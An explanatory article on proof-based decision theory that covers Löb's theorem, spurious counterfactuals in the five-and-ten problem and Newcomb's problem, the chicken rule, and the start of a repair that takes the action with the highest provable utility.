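# Choosing the action with the highest provable utility: a repair for spurious proofs in proof-based decision theory, and where it fails

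## How an agent can choose by proving what its actions lead to

Proof-based decision theory studies agents that choose actions by searching for mathematical proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, the utility is u", where utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is for the agent. The agent then acts on what it has proved. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the forum LessWrong worked out much of the theory in the early 2010s. They wanted an exact definition of a good decision for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In the simplest designs, a valid proof can lead the agent to take the worse action. One repair is to collect every provable pair of action and utility and take the action from the pair with the highest utility.

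Nobody intended these agents as practical software. Slepnev, one of the theory's originators, asks in his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost". He sets aside both modelling human choice and building efficient algorithms.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two closed boxes and can take either the large box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). The small box always contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor foresees that the agent will one-box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor sets the contents before the agent chooses.

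Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, scores an action by holding fixed everything the action does not cause, including the contents of the boxes. If p is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing scores higher for every p. Yet with a perfect predictor, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 and every one-boxer with $1,000,000. Soares and Fallenstein make the same objection in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, using a game between two identical programs. They argue that the causal calculation ignores the logical constraint that two runs of one deterministic program cannot give different answers. Many decision theorists still defend the causal verdict, arguing that the agent gains by following it whatever the other program does.

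Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a different view, which became updateless decision theory (UDT). On this view, an agent should decide as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs, including inside the predictor. This favours one-boxing, but it is hard to make precise. To compare its options, the agent needs counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if it took each action, including the ones it does not take. But a deterministic program returns one particular action, and it is logically impossible for it to return any other.

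An agent that searches for proofs about its actions doesn't need a graph of which algorithms affect which events. A proof that a given output leads to a given utility has to account for every place where the agent's algorithm matters, so nobody needs to mark those places beforehand. The alternative is to draw such a graph, change the agent's output in it, and follow the effects. Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles to this. Someone would have to find every copy of the agent's algorithm in the world, including copies in another programming language, and it is unclear how a change in one algorithm's output should spread to the others.

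### The universe and the agent as programs

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov, gives the model its usual form. The universe is a program U that takes no input, runs the agent as a subroutine, and returns a utility. The agent is a program A that takes no input and returns an action. A has access to the source code of both. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

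```
U():
    prediction = A()
    large_box  = 1,000,000 if prediction is 1, otherwise 0
    choice     = A()
    if choice is 1: return large_box
    if choice is 2: return large_box + 1,000
```

The program calls A twice, once as the predictor's forecast and once as the choice itself.

The agent A cannot run U, because U would call A, which would run U again, endlessly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the same regress between two programs that try to simulate each other. So A proves theorems about U's code instead of running it. A can also refer to its own code, through a standard trick called quining.

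For Newcomb's problem the proofs are short. If A()=1, U puts the million in the large box and returns it, so "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" is a theorem. The same reasoning gives "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Neither proof depends on how A works. An agent that compares these two theorems, and no others, one-boxes and gets the million. Scrambling U's code would make no difference as long as the agent could prove the two versions equivalent.

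### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The agent needs a formal theory to prove things in, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms are basic facts about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and an induction principle for every formula (Church 2022, *Provability Logic*, lecture notes). Because sentences, proofs and runs of programs can be coded as numbers, PA can express claims about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves. The notation □φ means "φ is provable in PA", and ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as 0=1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent.

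A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement of its own consistency. Adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom therefore gives a theory that is consistent but unsound, since it proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

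Gödel's theorem also implies a limit that matters for agents. PA can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in PA, though it can often prove that a sentence is provable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if PA fails to prove even one sentence, it is consistent. PA can prove this implication. If it proved "φ is unprovable" for any φ, it would therefore also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

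Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if PA proves a sentence of the form □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), then PA proves φ. All sentences of this form are true, because PA is sound, but PA proves them only in the trivial case where it already proves φ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. The proof in Church's notes goes roughly as follows.

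1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. A general construction for self-reference, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. PA can reason about its own proofs. If ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, and so is □ψ, because PA can verify any proof that exists. Together they make φ provable. Hence PA proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Combined with the supposition, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA has just proved ψ. It can verify that proof, which gives □ψ, and then step 3 gives φ.

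Replacing φ with ⊥ in the theorem gives Gödel's second theorem. If PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction. Accordingly, nLab's *Löb's theorem* presents Löb's result as a generalisation of Gödel's.

According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, the theorem matters here because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. Suppose an agent presses a button exactly if PA proves that it will. The agent presses the button, though the rule might seem to allow either outcome. Let φ be "the agent presses the button". The rule makes □φ → φ provable in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, which triggers the press.

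### The provability oracle

A program that lists the proofs of PA one by one will eventually reach a proof of a given statement if one exists. If none exists, the program runs forever without ever determining that there is no proof. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that must compare actions, or fall back on a default when it has proved nothing useful.

The model therefore includes a provability oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves any given sentence. Slepnev's 2011 model obtains one from a halting oracle, which determines whether a given program ever stops. The agent uses it to check whether a program that searches for the proof in question would stop. No real computer could contain such a device, but Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable in a model meant to define what choosing well is. An earlier model instead stopped the search at a fixed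 proof length, and Slepnev objected that nothing in the universe program determines what that length should be.

When the agent acts because the oracle has answered "no proof", its action depends on a fact that PA cannot prove. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* counts this as an advantage. The universe is still deterministic, but PA may be unable to prove which action the agent will take, so statements about the other actions need not be vacuous.

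### Working out sentences stage by stage

Reasoning about such agents produces sentences with boxes inside boxes, and some of these sentences refer to themselves. They are easy to handle in provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), the modal logic whose box means provability in PA. According to Slepnev's slides, the GL version of the model is equivalent to the arithmetic version and has the advantage of being decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether GL proves a given formula. Modal UDT, the most studied form of the repaired agent, uses the GL version.

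For sentences made only of ⊥, boxes and the ordinary connectives, the procedure amounts to evaluating the sentence at stages 0, 1, 2 and so on.

- ⊥ is false at every stage.
- "Not", "and", "or" and "if" work at each stage as they do in ordinary logic.
- □φ holds at a stage if φ holds at every earlier stage.

PA proves the sentence if and only if it holds at every stage. The sentence is true of the natural numbers if and only if it holds at every stage from some point on.

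The sentence □⊥ holds at stage 0, because there is no earlier stage at which ⊥ could fail. It fails at every later stage, because ⊥ is false at stage 0. So □⊥ is false. Its negation ¬□⊥ is true because it holds from stage 1 onwards, but unprovable because it fails at stage 0, which agrees with Gödel's second theorem.

Now take a sentence p with p ↔ □¬p, so that p is equivalent to the claim that PA refutes p. At stage 0, □¬p holds automatically, so p holds. At any later stage, □¬p requires that p failed at every earlier stage. Since p holds at stage 0, it fails at stage 1 and every stage after that.

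| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| p, where p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false |

The rows for □⊥ and p are identical, so p ↔ □⊥ holds at every stage and PA proves it. The self-referential sentence p is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent.

The textbook basis for the method is *On GL*, a chapter of Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (2010), where the set of stages at which a sentence holds is called its trace. Boolos proves that every sentence of this kind is equivalent in GL to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by ordinary connectives. A sentence with i boxes in front of ⊥ holds at exactly the stages below i. PA proves that each sentence in this series implies the next, which rules out every combination of truth values except those where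 the series is false up to some point and true from there on. Each stage is one such combination, so a sentence that holds at all of them is provable. Every sentence in the series is actually false, because PA is sound, and for any given sentence a late enough stage gives its actual truth value.

An equation can define a sentence in terms of itself as long as every self-reference is inside a box, because the sentence's value at each stage then depends only on earlier stages. Barasz and colleagues state the theorems that such an equation always has a solution in GL and that any two solutions are provably equivalent.

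Newcomb's problem fits the method well. Let A now be the sentence "the agent one-boxes" and M the sentence "the agent gets the million". The predictor ensures that M ↔ A. A very simple agent, of a kind that appears in Slepnev's slides, one-boxes exactly if PA proves that one-boxing leads to the million, so that A ↔ □(A → M). Since A and M have the same truth value at every stage, A → M is true at every stage. So □(A → M) is true at every stage, and so is A, which means PA proves that the agent one-boxes.

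### What "if" means, and the five-and-ten problem

The "if" in all these proofs is material implication, which is weaker than the "if" of everyday deliberation. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Church includes this principle among the logical axioms, as ¬P → (P → Q).

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes. Then "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" is true, but so are "A()=2 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=5,000,000", because A()=2 is false. If PA can also prove that the agent does not two-box, it can prove all three implications. They are logically on a par, although only $1,000 is what anyone would mean by the result of two-boxing.

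The five-and-ten problem shows the difficulty without a predictor. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. The universe program U() returns 5 if A()=5 and 10 if A()=10, so PA proves both "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=10" from the code. But if the agent takes the $5, then "A()=10 implies U()=0" is also vacuously true. An agent that found a proof of this statement before deciding would have a formally valid reason to take the $5, and doing so would make the statement true. The problem is how an agent should search for proofs, and which ones it should act on, so that it reliably takes the $10.

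## Spurious proofs and the rule that accepts the first proof found

The simplest search accepts one proved utility per action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives an exact version. For each action, the agent has an ordered list of the possible utilities. It works down the list, asking the provability oracle whether PA proves that taking the action implies getting that utility. At the first "yes", it assigns that utility to the action and moves on to the next action.

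```
A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u, in the order of a's list:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                credit a with u
                go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest credit
```

This is the first-proof rule. If two actions tie, the agent takes the higher-numbered one. "First" refers to the order in which the agent asks its questions. Proof length makes no difference, because the oracle answers every question immediately. Benson-Tilsen assumes that PA can prove the true utility of each action from the code of U, so every search ends with a utility credited to the action.

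The utility the agent assigns to an action is always either the action's true utility or the first utility on its list. Suppose the search stopped at a false utility. PA would then prove two different utilities for the action, which together imply that the agent does not take it. PA would therefore also prove every statement of the form "if I take this action, the utility is u", so the search would have stopped at the first utility on the list.

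### What makes a proof spurious

A proof of "if I take a, the utility is u" is spurious if it is valid but its conclusion holds only because the agent does not take a. An argument that reached "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" by misreading the code of U would be invalid, not spurious. Invalid arguments cannot affect the choices of the agents discussed here, because the oracle returns "yes" only if a valid proof exists.

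Many spurious proofs do no harm. Suppose the agent takes the $10 bill and PA proves that it does. PA then also proves "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $0". An agent that finds this proof wrongly values the $5 bill at $0, but it still takes the $10.

A vacuous implication does harm when it is about the better action. If the agent proves that taking the $10 bill yields $0, it takes the $5 bill. The LessWrong page *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term "spurious counterfactual" only for this case, where an action gets a low evaluation that is provable only because it is self-fulfilling. The low evaluation makes the agent avoid the action, which makes the implication true. Slepnev described the same problem in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He called such statements "silly" and the ones an agent ought to use "serious", and added that nobody could say exactly how they differ.

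A vacuous implication can also make an action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a procedure that must name the best action available to another program. The program could return High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. PA therefore proves that the program does not return Med, and so also proves that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure looks for a proof that an action leads to the outcome 3 and checks Med before High, it names Med as the best action.

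### How the agent comes to take the $5

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for these agents, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Benson-Tilsen sets out the argument for the five-and-ten problem. The agent here first tries a payoff of $5 for taking the $5 bill and a payoff of $0 for taking the $10 bill. An asterisk marks the steps that depend on this order.

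1. PA proves "A()=5 implies U()=5" from the code of U.
2. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves □(A()=5 → U()=5).
3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof, and so credits the $5 bill with $5.
4. Now suppose, inside PA, that the agent provably takes the $5. In symbols, suppose □(A()=5).
5. The agent cannot take both bills, so it is also provable that it does not take the $10: □(A()≠10).
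6. An implication with a false first half is true, so □(A()=10 → U()=0).
7. (*) The agent finds the proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" before any other proof about the $10 bill, and so credits that bill with $0.
8. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5. PA has now proved □(A()=5) → A()=5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()=5.

PA is sound, so the agent really does take the $5.

Up to step 8, the argument shows only that if there were a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent would take it. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, even though in everyday reasoning the conditional would be no evidence of this. The spurious proof that the agent acts on therefore exists too.

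The oracle ensures that the agent gets a "yes" whenever it asks about a provable statement, but the agent may settle on another statement before asking about that one. PA can complete step 3 because $5 is the first entry on the list for the $5 bill, and step 7 because $0 is the first entry for the $10 bill. This requires the agent to know its own search order, which it can read in its source code. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that searches for proofs.

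The same argument cannot also prove that the agent takes the $10, because PA would then prove two contradictory statements. For this agent, the argument fails at step 3. To prove that the agent credits the $10 bill with $10, PA would have to prove that the agent first asks about $0 and gets the answer "no". That would mean proving that a sentence is unprovable, which PA can never do.

If the agent provably takes the $10, then a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0" would make it provable that the utility is both 10 and 0, so PA would be inconsistent. PA can therefore show only that "if A()=10 is provable and PA is consistent, then A()=10". Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, it cannot drop the consistency condition, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

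### Checking the result by stages

The method of stages gives the same answer with less work. U never returns 0, so "A()=10 implies U()=0" is true exactly if the agent does not take the $10, which means that it takes the $5. The agent credits the $10 bill with $0 exactly if PA proves this implication. So the whole agent reduces to one equation, in which F stands for "the agent takes the $5":

F ↔ □F

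The agent that presses a button exactly if PA proves that it will press it satisfies the same equation.

At stage 0 every boxed sentence holds, so each bill gets the first credit on its list. That is $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill, so the agent takes the $5. Because the agent did not take the $10 at stage 0, "A()=10 implies U()=0" held there. Stage 0 is the only stage before stage 1, so the credits and the choice are the same at stage 1. The same reasoning applies at every later stage.

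| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the $5 bill | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| □(A()=10 → U()=0) | true | true | true |
| Credit for the $10 bill | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Bill taken | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The agent takes the $5 at every stage, so PA proves that it does. Benson-Tilsen's general theorem on search orders yields the same choice.

The true value of the $10 bill doesn't affect this calculation, because the agent stops at $0 before reaching that value on the list. If the bill were worth a million dollars, the agent would still take the $5. The fault can also undo the result in Newcomb's problem. If an agent tries $0 first for one-boxing and $1,000 first for two-boxing, it two-boxes at every stage and gets $1,000.

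### Why the right proof does not save the agent

PA does prove "A()=10 implies U()=10", and the proof is easy. But under the first-proof rule, the agent stops searching once an action has a credit, so whether it ever checks this statement depends on the order of the list.

An ordinary search order can cause the failure too. Suppose the agent counts upwards from $0 for both bills. At stage 0 it credits both with $0 and chooses by its tie-breaking rule. Whichever bill it takes, the implication "if I take the other one, I get $0" holds at that stage, while the corresponding implication about the bill it took fails. From stage 1 on, the agent therefore credits the bill it took with its true value and the other with $0, so it never changes its choice.

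| Tried for the $5 bill | Tried for the $10 bill | Ties go to | Credits at stage 0 | Credits from stage 1 | Bill taken at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 first | $0 first | either | $5 and $0 | $5 and $0 | $5 |
| $5 first | $10 first | either | $5 and $10 | $5 and $10 | $10 |
| $0, $1, $2, ... | $0, $1, $2, ... | the $5 bill | $0 and $0 | $5 and $0 | $5 |
| $0, $1, $2, ... | $0, $1, $2, ... | the $10 bill | $0 and $0 | $0 and $10 | $10 |

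In the last two rows, the numbering of the actions alone determines whether the agent loses $5.

Searching for the shortest proof first does not guarantee that the agent finds a genuine proof before a spurious one either. As cousin_it notes, a long computation in one branch of U lengthens the genuine proof about that branch, but a spurious proof can ignore the branch.

The agent might instead try to recognise spurious proofs and discard them. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested two tests. The first rejects "P implies Q" if its shortest proof works by proving that P is false or that Q is true. The second trusts an implication if PA can prove it without using the agent's code. According to the replies, participants in an earlier workshop had already considered both. The first test depends on the details of the formal system, which someone could tweak to make some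 proofs longer than others. The second needs a clean separation between the agent and the rest of U, which may not be available because the agent has to find its own copies in the code.

Benson-Tilsen considers a similar shortcut, proving what would happen if an arbitrary program replaced the agent and returned a given action. This gives the correct values in the five-and-ten problem, where only the returned action matters. Benson-Tilsen does not use it because the aim is to study agents that can deduce which other programs are copies of themselves.

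### A bad decision without a false step

An agent whose every belief is a theorem of a sound theory believes nothing false, so another objection is that it can hardly be reasoning badly. The mistake is in the rule that turns proofs into actions. Taking the action with the highest credit makes sense only if the credits show what each action would lead to, and a true material implication about an action the agent does not take does not show this.

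Soares and Fallenstein give an example of the difference from outside decision theory. It seems right to say that internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. This would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP. But given that proof, formal logic equally supports the claim that encryption would be fine if P equalled NP.

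The same difficulty arises when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. A comment on an earlier forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a world that returns 1000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent relies on a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and it gives 99% to both "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both statements true. The function would score almost perfectly on a test of how much probability it gives to false statements, even though relying on it left the agent with 995 less than action 1 would have returned.

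### Whether a little randomness would help

Spurious proofs about an action depend on certainty that the agent will not take it. Dmytry, a commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post, therefore proposed that the agent treat its own output as slightly uncertain, by assuming a small probability that it will change its mind.

Forced randomness works in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent picks a bill at random with some small probability ε. Then it takes the $10 with probability at least ε/2, so "the agent does not take the $10" is no longer a theorem. Slepnev pointed out that "A()=a" also stops being a purely logical statement, so the agent has to compare expected utilities conditional on each action instead of looking for implications. The expected utility given that it takes the $10 is 10, however small ε is. Without the forced randomness, an agent certain not to take the $10 would have to condition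 on an event of probability zero, and the result would be undefined. Benson-Tilsen describes this problem as the form that spurious counterfactuals take for agents that reason with probabilities.

Slepnev's more serious objection concerns problems in which the agent's program runs more than once, as in Newcomb's problem, where it runs for both the forecast and the choice. If the runs use independent randomness, the agent can infer nothing about the forecast from a random slip in its choice. Whatever the agent chooses, the million is there with probability 1 − ε/2 if the program normally one-boxes, and ε/2 if it normally two-boxes. In both cases two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes, as it would under causal decision theory.

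If both runs share one source of randomness, they always slip together. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, which is the comparison the agent should make. But someone has to find both runs in the code of U and connect them to the same source. That amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, which searching for proofs was meant to make unnecessary.

Dmytry replied that every real agent has some uncorrelated randomness in its output, so a theory that cannot handle it is of little use. Slepnev answered that proof-based agents can deal with a random world, but he doubted that randomness alone could remove spurious proofs.

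## Taking any action the agent can prove it will not take

The harmful proofs all depend on PA proving that the agent does not take some action. The first repair, known as the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe", prevents this. Before comparing utilities, the agent looks for an action that PA proves it will not take. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

The idea comes from the halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it halts, because a program could run the predictor on its own source code and then do the opposite. Nesov (2012) explains in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that an agent can use the same trick against any predictor it can simulate, including its own theory. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, the agent would take it and make the theorem false. Since PA proves nothing false,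 it proves no such theorem.

An earlier post, *Controlling Constant Programs*, had assumed that an agent normally can't prove two different utilities for the same action. A commenter asked why not, since two such proofs would show by contradiction that the agent doesn't take the action. The reply proposed the chicken rule. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov dates his explicit version of the rule to April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle. Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much cleaner result there, which Slepnev published.

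### The algorithm and why it works

The agent in Slepnev's model runs two loops.

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() is not a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        if there is none: break down
    return the action with the highest utility found
```

The proof that this agent chooses well takes five steps. Each of the first four needs an assumption, and the fifth follows from them.

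1. The first loop never returns an action. If it returned a, PA would have proved that the agent does not take a, and the agent would have taken it. This step assumes that PA is sound.
2. PA therefore does not prove "A() is not a" for any action a. If it did, the first loop would have found out and returned something. This step assumes that the oracle always answers correctly.
3. No action has two provable utilities. As under the first-proof rule, two different provable utilities for a would give a proof that the agent does not take a, which step 2 rules out. This step assumes only that PA can prove that U returns a single value.
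4. Every action has at least one provable utility. This is an assumption about the problem. It holds in Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem, where the utilities follow from the code of U.
5. The second loop therefore finds exactly the utilities that follow from U's code, and the agent takes the best action. The search order makes no difference, because each action has only one utility to find.

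Slepnev originally wrote that a return from the first loop would make the theory inconsistent, but readers pointed out that it would only make the theory unsound. For a contradiction, PA would also have to prove that the agent does take the action. PA can prove this for the first action on the agent's list, because it can verify the proof that triggers the rule. For the second action, PA would also have to prove that the rule did not already apply to the first, which it cannot do because it cannot prove that anything is unprovable.

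When there are two actions, it is enough to make an assumption weaker than soundness, namely that PA remains consistent when Con(PA) is added as an axiom. Con(PA) is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA refuted the second action, the extended theory would be inconsistent, because the extra axiom supplies the missing step. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) uses the consistency of this extended theory to prove that a two-action version of the agent cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each further action on the list requires another layer of consistency, and soundness implies all of them.

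Step 4 fails in many problems. Slepnev says it is easy to write a universe in which the agent breaks down, and that games between players with different programs or payoffs often produce such universes. A commenter suggested valuing an action at zero if it has no provable utility. Slepnev agreed that this agent would run, but he was reluctant to call it optimal.

### The five-and-ten problem again

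The first-proof agent took the $5 because PA could prove that if "A()=5" is provable, then A()=5. This argument fails with the chicken rule, because if "A()=5" were provable, "A() is not 10" would be provable too, and the agent would take the $10.

To apply the method of stages, suppose the agent checks the $5 bill first. At stage 0 every boxed sentence holds, so the rule makes the agent take the $5 bill. At stage 1, □(A()≠5) fails because the agent took the $5 at stage 0, but □(A()≠10) holds, so the rule makes the agent take the $10 bill. By stage 2 the agent has taken each bill at an earlier stage, so neither sentence holds. The agent then reaches the second loop, where the only provable utilities are $5 and $10.

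| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A()≠5) | true | false | false | false |
| □(A()≠10) | true | true | false | false |
| Chicken rule fires on | the $5 bill | the $10 bill | neither | neither |
| Bill taken | $5 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The agent takes the $10 at every stage from 1 onwards, so it actually takes the $10. PA can't prove this, because the claim is false at stage 0. If the agent checks the $10 bill first, it takes the $10 at stage 0, the $5 at stage 1 and the $10 from then on. It still actually takes the $10, and PA still can't prove it.

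The rule also works without an oracle if there is a known upper bound L on the length of the genuine proofs. If the agent also found a conflicting proof of length at most L, the two could be combined into a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent will not take the action. So, as Nesov shows, the agent only has to check for such proofs up to that length before it compares utilities. A commenter objected that the length of this check is part of the agent's code, so increasing it could also increase L. Nesov agreed that this was possible and said the method needs a value of L that remains an upper bound after the change.

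### The loss of self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule not fully satisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. A comment on *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving Couldness* describes the rule similarly but treats this as a benefit, because knowing how one's own algorithm behaves is inconvenient for deliberation, and an agent that would act against any such fact it deduced can never deduce one.

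In his 2012 post, which predates this complaint, Nesov notes that the rule can leave conditional predictions intact. The rule makes "I will cooperate" unprovable, but "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" may remain provable, and agents need such statements to reach cooperation. He also suggests that an event the agent can predict only by assuming its own action is a good candidate for one it controls.

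One commenter on Slepnev's post proposed that the agent keep its self-knowledge but drop the chicken rule, ignore any action it provably does not take, and choose the best of the rest. Nesov objected that if PA proved that the agent takes a particular action, the agent would take it without comparing it with any alternative. He called this fatalist decision-making, in which the agent works out what it will do according to the laws of nature instead of what it should do.

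The five-and-ten problem supports his claim. At stage 0 this agent has to ignore both bills, so it needs a default. If the default is the $5, the agent takes the $5 at stage 0. At stage 1 it provably does not take the $10, so only the $5 remains, and the same happens at every later stage. The agent gets $5 because of its default, much as the first-proof agent got $5 because of its search order.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that agents using the first-proof rule cannot avoid the sacrifice. Such an agent can imitate the chicken rule by putting a fictitious infinite utility first on every action's list. PA can prove that an action yields infinite utility only by proving that the agent does not take it. The agent would then credit the action with infinite utility and take it, contradicting the proof. Putting the largest possible utility first has the same effect, and the maximising rule relies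 on this.

According to the theorem, no other search order guarantees the best action when the designer knows only which actions and utilities are possible. Suppose the lowest first entry on any action's list is below some possible utility. Another action might be worth that higher utility, and then the agent never takes the action with the lowest first entry, even if it is worth far more. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "small evidence" that the sacrifice may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The rule is also harder to state for agents that reason with probabilities.

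### Whether the agent would keep the rule

Benson-Tilsen also questions whether an agent that can rewrite its own source code would delete the chicken rule. The rule's presence in the code stops PA from proving which bill the agent takes, and without it the agent may go back to taking the $5. Deleting it might still look harmless, because the rule never fires.

An agent that reasons in PA has trouble recognizing the value of the rule. Suppose that, before choosing a bill, it can either keep its code or replace it with a program that always takes the $10. PA proves that the replacement gets $10, but not that the existing code does, because PA cannot prove which bill that code takes. Slepnev's algorithm could not assign a utility to keeping the code, so it would break down. An agent that compared only provable utilities would choose the replacement. This loses no money here, but a program that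 always takes the $10 is useless in any other problem. Benson-Tilsen leaves this difficulty unresolved.

### What an outside observer can prove

The rule makes the agent's choice unprovable only in the theory whose proofs the agent checks. An observer who adds Con(PA) to PA can prove that the agent in the table takes the $10. One reader of Slepnev's post thought this made the result incoherent, since a theory that proves which action the agent takes also proves which ones it doesn't. The replies explained that the theory used to analyse the agent is different from the theory the agent uses. The observer's proof does not trigger the rule because the agent never checks proofs in the observer's theory.

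Leong argues in *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* that spurious counterfactuals can return through facts correlated with the choice. In one example, an agent pictures a number if and only if it is about to choose that number. An observer proves from brain scans that the agent will picture a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. If the agent chose 10, it would picture a 10 and not a 5. This contradicts what the observer has proved, so the observer can prove that choosing 10 yields any utility whatsoever. In Leong's other example, the observer uses the scans to prove what a perfect predictor will forecast.

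This is a problem for the observer, who has no chicken rule, but not for Slepnev's agent. If PA proved that the agent pictures a 5 and that choosing 10 means picturing a 10 instead, PA would also prove that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports every theorem, however indirect the proof, so the rule would apply. The agent would have the problem only if its check missed the indirect proof, or if it used the scans when working out utilities but not when checking the rule.

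Leong's more general criticism is that the rule is a hack that rules out one contradiction without providing a way to construct counterfactuals. Nesov had at first hoped that it did provide one. PA never proves that the agent won't take a given action, so for every action a, adding "A()=a" to PA gives a consistent theory of what follows from a. He soon decided that this was less interesting than he had thought. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse would have much the same effect, though it would require first finding every copy of the agent in the world.

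The table supports Leong's criticism. The agent takes the $5 only at stage 0, where □⊥ holds, so the theory that describes taking the $5 also implies that PA is inconsistent. This is harmless in the five-and-ten problem, because the value of a bill does not depend on whether PA is consistent.

### Utilities that are real numbers

The last line of Slepnev's algorithm assumes that the agent can tell which utility is highest, as it can for whole numbers and fractions. According to *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, it cannot always do so for real numbers, because no procedure, even with an oracle, can decide in general whether two of them are equal. Real numbers also have no standard written form, so which of two utilities is larger may depend on what the agent does.

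The post proposes that the agent look for lower bounds instead. The agent spends a fixed time t listing proofs of statements of the form "A()=a implies U() is at least u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest bound. Irrational utilities are not a problem, because there is always a fraction between two different real numbers. But if t is too short, the agent may have to act before its bounds are precise enough to show which action is best.

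A commenter preferred to drop the time limit and have the agent prove upper and lower bounds on each action's utility, acting once the ranges no longer overlapped. This finds the best action if all the utilities differ, but the ranges for two equal utilities would always overlap. The method also brings back spurious proofs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that quickly proved it would not one-box could also prove that one-boxing yields exactly $0, and it would then two-box. The commenter proposed adding the chicken rule to fix this, and the post's author eventually agreed that the combination works.

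The version with lower bounds needs no chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem, if t is long enough, the agent finds the proof that one-boxing yields at least $1,000,000. It then takes an action with a proved lower bound at least that high. Because PA is sound, the agent receives at least that much, which it can do only by one-boxing.

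## Taking the action with the highest provable utility

The idea behind the agent that looked for lower bounds also works for exact utilities. Under the maximising rule, an agent collects every pair of an action a and a utility u for which PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u", instead of crediting each action with the first utility it can prove. It then takes the action from the pair with the highest utility.

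```
A():
    pairs = every (a, u) such that PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
    if there are no pairs: return a default action
    return the action from the pair with the highest u
```

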